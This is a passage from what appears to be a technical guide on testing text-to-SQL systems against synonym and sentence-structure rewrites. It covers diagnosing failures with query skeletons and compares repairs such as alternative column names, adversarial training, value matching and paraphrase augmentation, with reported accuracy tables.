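| gpt-oss-20B | 77.1% | 69.1% | 7.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4% | 68.4% | 8.0 |
| o3-mini | 76.4% | 70.2% | 6.2 |

*SPENCE* calls the two sets of results comparable, and accuracy fell steadily with distance in both. But the drop was clearly smaller in one set (six to eight points) than in the other (more than ten). Part of the loss therefore seems to depend on how a particular model writes, perhaps because GPT-5 changed more of the vocabulary or left out more details.

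The failures it prints differ from the typical failure on a synonym. In one, the rewritten question asked for the "unique countries" of singers over 20. The model chose the right table, column and condition but left out `DISTINCT`, so the same country could appear more than once. In Spider-Syn, by contrast, the older systems mostly kept the form of the query but chose the wrong column. These examples are consistent with the idea that the two kinds of rewrite cause different errors, but they are too few to establish a general pattern.

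*OmniSQL* reports losses of 7.8 to 16.4 points for language models on Spider-Syn. That range overlaps with the range of these drops, and the two papers used different models and scoring, so comparing them doesn't show which kind of rewrite is harder for the same model. The paraphrase test by Safarzadeh and colleagues doesn't show this either, because its rewrites change words and structure together.

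Vasu and Mangannavar's study of questions about an image classifier is the one recent test that scores synonyms and grammar separately. Their language model did worse on changed grammar than on synonyms, the opposite of the pattern in Dr.Spider. But it had been trained on many of the synonyms, so the result is weak evidence of how a general model would handle an unfamiliar database.

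## Repairing each kind of failure

The kind of rewrite that triggers a failure is only a first clue to its cause. A synonym can make a system drop a whole condition, and a reordered sentence can make it pick the wrong column. To choose a repair, the tester compares the system's query with the gold query for each rewrite that turned a right answer into a wrong one.

### From a failed rewrite to its cause

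The tester should check the gold query first, because if it is wrong, the parser may not need repair. In one example from Huang and colleagues, all three parsers failed on a request for "the nonstop flight and fare from toronto to st. petersburg" after a program duplicated the word "from". But the parsers' outputs include the fare and the gold query doesn't, so they were arguably closer to the request.

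A quick way to sort the remaining failures is to replace every table name, column name and value in both queries with a placeholder. The gold query for the teacher question becomes:

```
SELECT [column] FROM [table]
WHERE [column] = [value]
ORDER BY [column] DESC;
```

In *Solid-SQL*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2024) call this a skeleton and use it to find similar examples for a language model. It also works for diagnosis. If the two skeletons match, the system chose a wrong table, column or value, which is a failure of schema linking. If they differ, the fault is more likely in the calculation, the sorting or the nesting of one query inside another.

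Each row below makes one kind of mistake in the query for the teachers from Leeds.

| Mistake | Rewrite that might cause it | Change from the gold query | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong table | "instructors" for "teachers" | `FROM staff`, if the database also had a staff table with the same columns | Names of other employees |
| Wrong column | "birthplace" for "hometown" | `WHERE name = 'Leeds'` | Nothing |
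| Wrong value | "Leeds in Yorkshire" for "Leeds" | `hometown = 'Leeds, Yorkshire'` | Nothing |
| Wrong aggregation | Clause moved to the front | `SELECT COUNT(*)`, with no sorting | The number 3 |
| Wrong sort | Sentence split in two | `ORDER BY age` without `DESC` | The right names, youngest first |
| Wrong nesting | Command turned into a question | Adds `AND age = (SELECT MAX(age) FROM teacher)` | Nothing, because the oldest teacher is from York |

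Three of the mistakes produce an empty table, so the tester can't tell from the result alone what to fix. A query can also contain several mistakes. The tester can correct one at a time and rerun the query, preferably also on a second copy of the data to expose accidental matches.

When there are hundreds of failures, scores for each part of the query give a faster overview. On Spider-Syn, Gan and colleagues scored the SELECT clause both with and without its aggregation. For RAT-SQL with BERT, synonyms lowered the score by almost the same amount either way (0.211 and 0.214), so aggregation errors weren't the cause.

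The score for queries combined with INTERSECT, UNION or EXCEPT fell from 0.550 to 0.344, and wrong names probably caused much of that drop too. The score depends on the names inside the combined queries as well as on how they are combined, and the system's choice of SQL keywords hardly changed.

### Giving each column several names

If synonyms cause linking failures, the simplest repair is a list of alternative names. Gan and colleagues call their version multiple-annotation selection:

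1. Store several names for each table and column. The teacher table might also have "instructor" and "educator", and the hometown column "birthplace" and "home city".
2. When a question arrives, check which of the stored names appear in it.
3. If one of a column's names appears, show the model that name. If none does, show the original name. Do the same for tables.

For "Show the names of instructors whose birthplace is Leeds, oldest first", the model's input would contain a table called instructor with the columns name, age and birthplace, so the table's wording would match the question again. If the system writes its SQL as text, a program must restore the original names before running the query.

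This raised the accuracy of RAT-SQL with BERT on Spider-Syn from 48.2% to 62.6%, but slightly lowered its accuracy on the original questions, from 69.7% to 67.4%. The gap between the two sets shrank from 21.5 points to 4.8, but 2.3 points of that came from the drop on the original questions. One likely reason for the drop is that an added name sometimes appears in a question where it refers to something else.

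The 62.6% is a best case, because the stored names were the same synonyms the annotators had used to write Spider-Syn. Gan and colleagues also built a list automatically from the nearest GloVe word vectors and tested both lists on rewrites that programs had chosen to make the unrepaired system fail.

| Questions | No repair | Annotators' names | GloVe names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Spider | 69.7% | 67.4% | 68.7% |
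| Spider-Syn | 48.2% | 62.6% | 56.0% |
| GloVe rewrites | 38.0% | 34.2% | 61.2% |
| BERT-Attack rewrites | 48.8% | 44.5% | 52.5% |

Each list worked best on the synonyms it contained. The annotators' list made the system about four points worse on synonyms from the other two sources. The GloVe list was less accurate but much longer, and it helped on all three sets of rewrites.

Whether a repair is worthwhile depends on how often users depart from the schema's wording. If it costs c points on ordinary wording and gains g points on rewordings, it raises overall accuracy when the share of reworded questions is above

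c / (c + g)

For the annotators' names, that is 2.3 / (2.3 + 14.4) ≈ 14%, as long as users choose words that are on the list.

A list of names can't help when the question only implies a column, as in "teachers from Leeds".

### Training on synonyms

Another approach, adversarial training, generates rewrites that make the system fail, adds them to its training questions and repeats the process. Gan and colleagues tried this with synonyms from BERT-Attack, which uses context, and from the nearest GloVe vectors, which don't depend on context. They also trained a version on Spider-Syn's training questions.

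| Training | Original Spider | Spider-Syn | GloVe rewrites | BERT-Attack rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions only | 69.7% | 48.2% | 38.0% | 48.8% |
| With BERT-Attack synonyms | 68.7% | 58.5% | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| With GloVe synonyms | 48.7% | 27.7% | 29.7% | 33.8% |
| On Spider-Syn | 67.8% | 59.9% | 49.6% | 54.9% |

Training with context-aware synonyms worked almost as well on Spider-Syn as training with the human-written ones. Training with GloVe synonyms lowered the system's score on the original questions by 21 points and made it worse even on GloVe rewrites, the kind it was trained on.

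Gan and colleagues suspect that the poor synonyms made the training examples contradict each other. When "trajectory" replaced "courses", the closest schema item by BERT's similarity measure became "grade conversion". Choosing the closest item would be wrong here, although it was right in examples with better synonyms, so a system that trains on both can't learn a consistent rule.

This is probably the main reason, since it would explain why accuracy fell everywhere. But there was no comparison with a filtered set of GloVe synonyms, so the training run could have failed for another reason. Poor rewrites don't always ruin training. Huang and colleagues trained parsers on unchecked automatic rewrites, many of which had changed the meaning, and the parsers still became more robust.

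The GloVe synonyms that ruined training were useful as alternative names. A bad alternative name matters only if a user types it, whereas a bad training example affects how the system handles other questions.

Combining the two repairs worked about as well as using the annotators' names alone. On Spider-Syn, a system scored 58.5% when trained with BERT-Attack synonyms, 62.6% with the annotators' names, and 62.2% with both.

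### Showing the model stored values

When a system picks the right column but writes the value incorrectly, it needs its input to include the value as the database stores it. More column names won't help. In the systems that Chang and colleagues tested, a program searches the question for text that matches a cell and puts the matching value beside the column name in the model's input. For the teacher question, the input would show "Leeds" next to hometown.

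This can give the model both the column to filter on and the spelling of the value. It raised T5-3B's score on value synonyms from 35.8% to 46.1%. These figures are labeled robustness accuracy in the paper's text, but the main results table lists 35.8% and 46.4% as plain accuracy after rewriting, so one of the labels may be wrong. The gain is about ten points either way.

Value matching also raised robustness accuracy from 68.7% to 78.1% on paraphrases where a value implied the column, as in "own cats" for "own cats as pets". Robustness accuracy fell when a comparison or a question phrase implied the column. Chang and colleagues think the model had learned to rely on matches to find the right column, so it did worse without one.

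Exact text matching still misses "US" when the cell contains "USA". A tester can store alternative spellings for common values, as with columns, or use a search that accepts near matches.

### Training on varied sentences

Repairing a structural failure usually means showing the system more ways to phrase a question, because a sentence structure has no list of alternative names.

Huang and colleagues took 20% of the training questions in each of their three sets, rewrote them with all six of their automatic methods, and trained the parsers on the enlarged sets. They plot the results for Coarse2Fine, which became more robust on all three sets, especially to reordered questions, back-translated questions and replaced words. Two other methods, which slightly altered the numbers representing each word instead of the wording, hardly worked. Joining existing questions in pairs and adding them to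 the training data brought no significant gain either, so the improvement seems to have come from the new wording and not just from having more data.

The rewrites may have reduced accuracy on the original questions, although Huang and colleagues conclude from significance tests that they did not. On ATIS, the flight questions, Coarse2Fine's accuracy fell from 86.2% to 80.2% with all six methods and to 62.6% with replaced content words alone. TranX's score with replaced content words alone is unusually high, so the two parsers' figures may have been switched, but even then one parser lost 17 points.

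Zhao and colleagues used GPT-3 and Codex to write the training rewrites for their LETA framework. The two models reworded questions, renamed columns and altered tables. For comparison, Zhao and colleagues built a baseline that altered tables by rule and used BERT-Attack to replace words in questions. The table shows accuracy on WikiTableQuestions.

| Training data | TAPAS, original | TAPAS, word-level | TAPAS, sentence-level | TAPEX, original | TAPEX, word-level | TAPEX, sentence-level |
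|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 48.3% | 38.6% | 41.1% | 57.3% | 49.2% | 49.5% |
| With baseline rewrites | 45.3% | 41.0% | 41.7% | 53.6% | 51.0% | 50.7% |
| With LETA rewrites | 46.5% | 43.1% | 43.6% | 55.3% | 52.4% | 52.9% |

LETA raised TAPAS's score by 2.5 points on sentence-level rewrites and lowered it by 1.8 on the original questions. By the formula above, that is a net gain only if more than about 42% of users' questions resemble the sentence-level rewrites. For TAPEX, the threshold is about 37%.

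Saparina and Lapata avoided this trade-off. Their ChatGPT rewordings roughly doubled Spider's training set, to 14,954 questions, for about $7.50. They checked 100 rewordings by hand and found six that were wrong. They trained T5-3B with value matching, PICARD, and RESDSQL, a system that selects tables and columns before it writes the query. None lost more than 0.1 points on the original Spider questions. The table gives each system's accuracy on the Dr.Spider paraphrases before and after the extra training.

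| What the paraphrase changes | T5-3B | PICARD | RESDSQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym for a column | 51.3% to 54.2% | 57.2% to 59.7% | 63.1% to 66.1% |
| Column implied by a question phrase | 61.7% to 70.5% | 64.9% to 73.1% | 63.9% to 76.3% |
| Synonym for a stored value | 46.4% to 53.0% | 53.0% to 57.1% | 53.2% to 55.1% |
| Only the general phrasing | 73.1% to 72.7% | 78.3% to 77.6% | 79.0% to 80.2% |
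| Average of all nine categories | 58.9% to 63.2% | 65.0% to 68.3% | 69.3% to 72.5% |

The largest gains in the table were on implied columns, and general phrasing hardly improved. T5-3B and PICARD had little to recover on general phrasing, because it had lowered their scores by only one or two points. RESDSQL recovered 1.2 of the 6.2 points it had lost. This training therefore seems to repair failures caused by missing column names better than those caused by unfamiliar structure.

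The extra training had one side effect. In a sample of 60 questions that T5-3B got wrong only afterwards, about 10% of the errors came from small changes to values, such as a full name in place of an abbreviation. A tester who trains on loose paraphrases should then check values separately.

### Whether one repair helps with both

Training on synonyms alone seems to help little with other kinds of rewording. Saparina and Lapata trained T5-3B on Spider-Syn's questions, using the same amount of data as when they trained it on their own rewordings. The model's average score on the Dr.Spider paraphrases rose only from 58.9% to 59.2%, and its score on GeoQuery, a test of 182 questions, fell from 54.4% to 49.5%.

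ChatGPT's word substitutions, used alone, raised the Dr.Spider average to 62.9%, almost as much as all the rewordings together. The difference from Spider-Syn may be that ChatGPT substituted more freely. Spider-Syn usually replaces one noun with another, while ChatGPT changed a company "with a market value greater than 100" to one "worth more than 100", which removes the column name and simplifies the grammar.

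Zhao and colleagues' baseline gives a similar result for sentence structure. Its question rewrites only replaced words, and with it TAPAS gained 2.4 points on word-level rewrites but 0.6 points, or about 14 questions, on sentence-level ones. TAPEX gained 1.8 and 1.2 points, respectively. The baseline also altered tables, which may have contributed to all four gains.

The evidence that training on restructured questions helps a model handle synonyms is weaker. Training on all of the ChatGPT rewordings raised T5-3B's score on Spider-Syn from 62.4% to 70.8%, but some of the prompts had asked for synonyms. To isolate the effect of structure, a tester would need to train on structural rewrites that keep every key word.

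A system's design can also make it more robust to one kind of change than another. Chang and colleagues compared two systems that read the question in the same way but built the query differently. The system that started with the query's overall form was more robust to paraphrased questions, while the one that started with the names and values was more robust to changes in the database, such as renamed columns.

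### Repairs for current language models

Most teams can't retrain the large model behind their interface, so they change its input. The simplest change is to add column descriptions. The prompt can list hometown as "also called birthplace or home city", so no program has to select one name for the model. But a description only helps with synonyms if it contains, or at least suggests, the words that users choose. The models in *OmniSQL* had descriptions and still lost accuracy on Spider-Syn, while the small model by Fu and colleagues, which also had other help, lost almost nothing. A tester can measure the effect by running the same rewrites with and without the descriptions.

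Liu and colleagues add a separate schema-linking step. A language model rewrites each training question twice, once with synonyms and once with a new sentence structure. They then train a smaller model to pick the tables and columns that the gold query uses, whatever the wording. The main model receives the whole schema, with an instruction to "focus on" the selected parts, so it can still find a column that the smaller model missed. It also receives worked examples whose skeletons resemble the question's, which are meant to help with the form of the query.

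Liu and colleagues report that their method improves on others by an average of 11.6% across three sets of altered questions and databases, including Spider-Syn and Dr.Spider. That average combines both kinds of rewording with other changes, so it doesn't show which kind of failure the method repairs.

*Rethinking Schema Linking* (2025) describes two other approaches. RSL-SQL first writes a query using the full schema, then builds a shorter schema from the tables and columns in that draft. It also runs partial queries to check that selection. E-SQL adds schema elements to the user's question before the model answers it. The question about "instructors" and "birthplace" might then mention "teacher" and "hometown" as well.

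A tester could also have a language model rewrite every question in a standard form, such as "Return name from teacher where hometown is Leeds, sorted by age, highest first". In principle, this would help with both synonyms and unusual structures. But rewriting can lose part of the request, as when the systems tested by Xu and colleagues dropped an output column. The interface should keep the original question in the prompt, and the tester should review a sample of the standard forms as carefully as any other rewrite.

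If a question has two defensible readings, training can't teach the interface which one the user meant. Suppose the teacher table gains a birthplace column and someone asks for teachers whose "place of origin" is Leeds. The interface can run both queries and ask the user to choose if the results differ. If the results match, it can answer and state which column it used. It shouldn't ask about unfamiliar words that have only one plausible match, such as "instructors" when the database has only a teacher table.

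### Retesting after a repair

After a repair, the tester should use rewrites that played no part in making it. This excludes synonyms from the stored list, rewrites used in training or as prompt examples, and failures the tester studied while designing the repair. The names that annotators supplied helped only with the synonyms they contained, so testing on those synonyms alone would have made the repair look more general than it was.

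Published gains don't always meet this standard. Zhao and colleagues based the types of question rewrites in LETA on the human rewrites in their own benchmark, and included ten of the human examples in its prompts for renaming columns. The gains therefore show how well the repair handles familiar types of change, and may overstate its effect on new ones.

The easiest safeguard is to set aside half of the original questions, with all their rewrites, before starting any repair. New questions for testing a list of names should be about the same database, but someone who hasn't seen the list should choose the synonyms. When training the system on restructured sentences, the tester can also hold back one type of change. For example, a system trained on moved clauses and split sentences can be tested on passives to see whether it learned anything more general.

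The tester should also rerun the original questions and the kind of rewrite that the repair wasn't meant to fix, because the repair can lower the score on either. If the results lead to another change in the system, the questions set aside for testing have influenced the repair, so the next test needs new ones.
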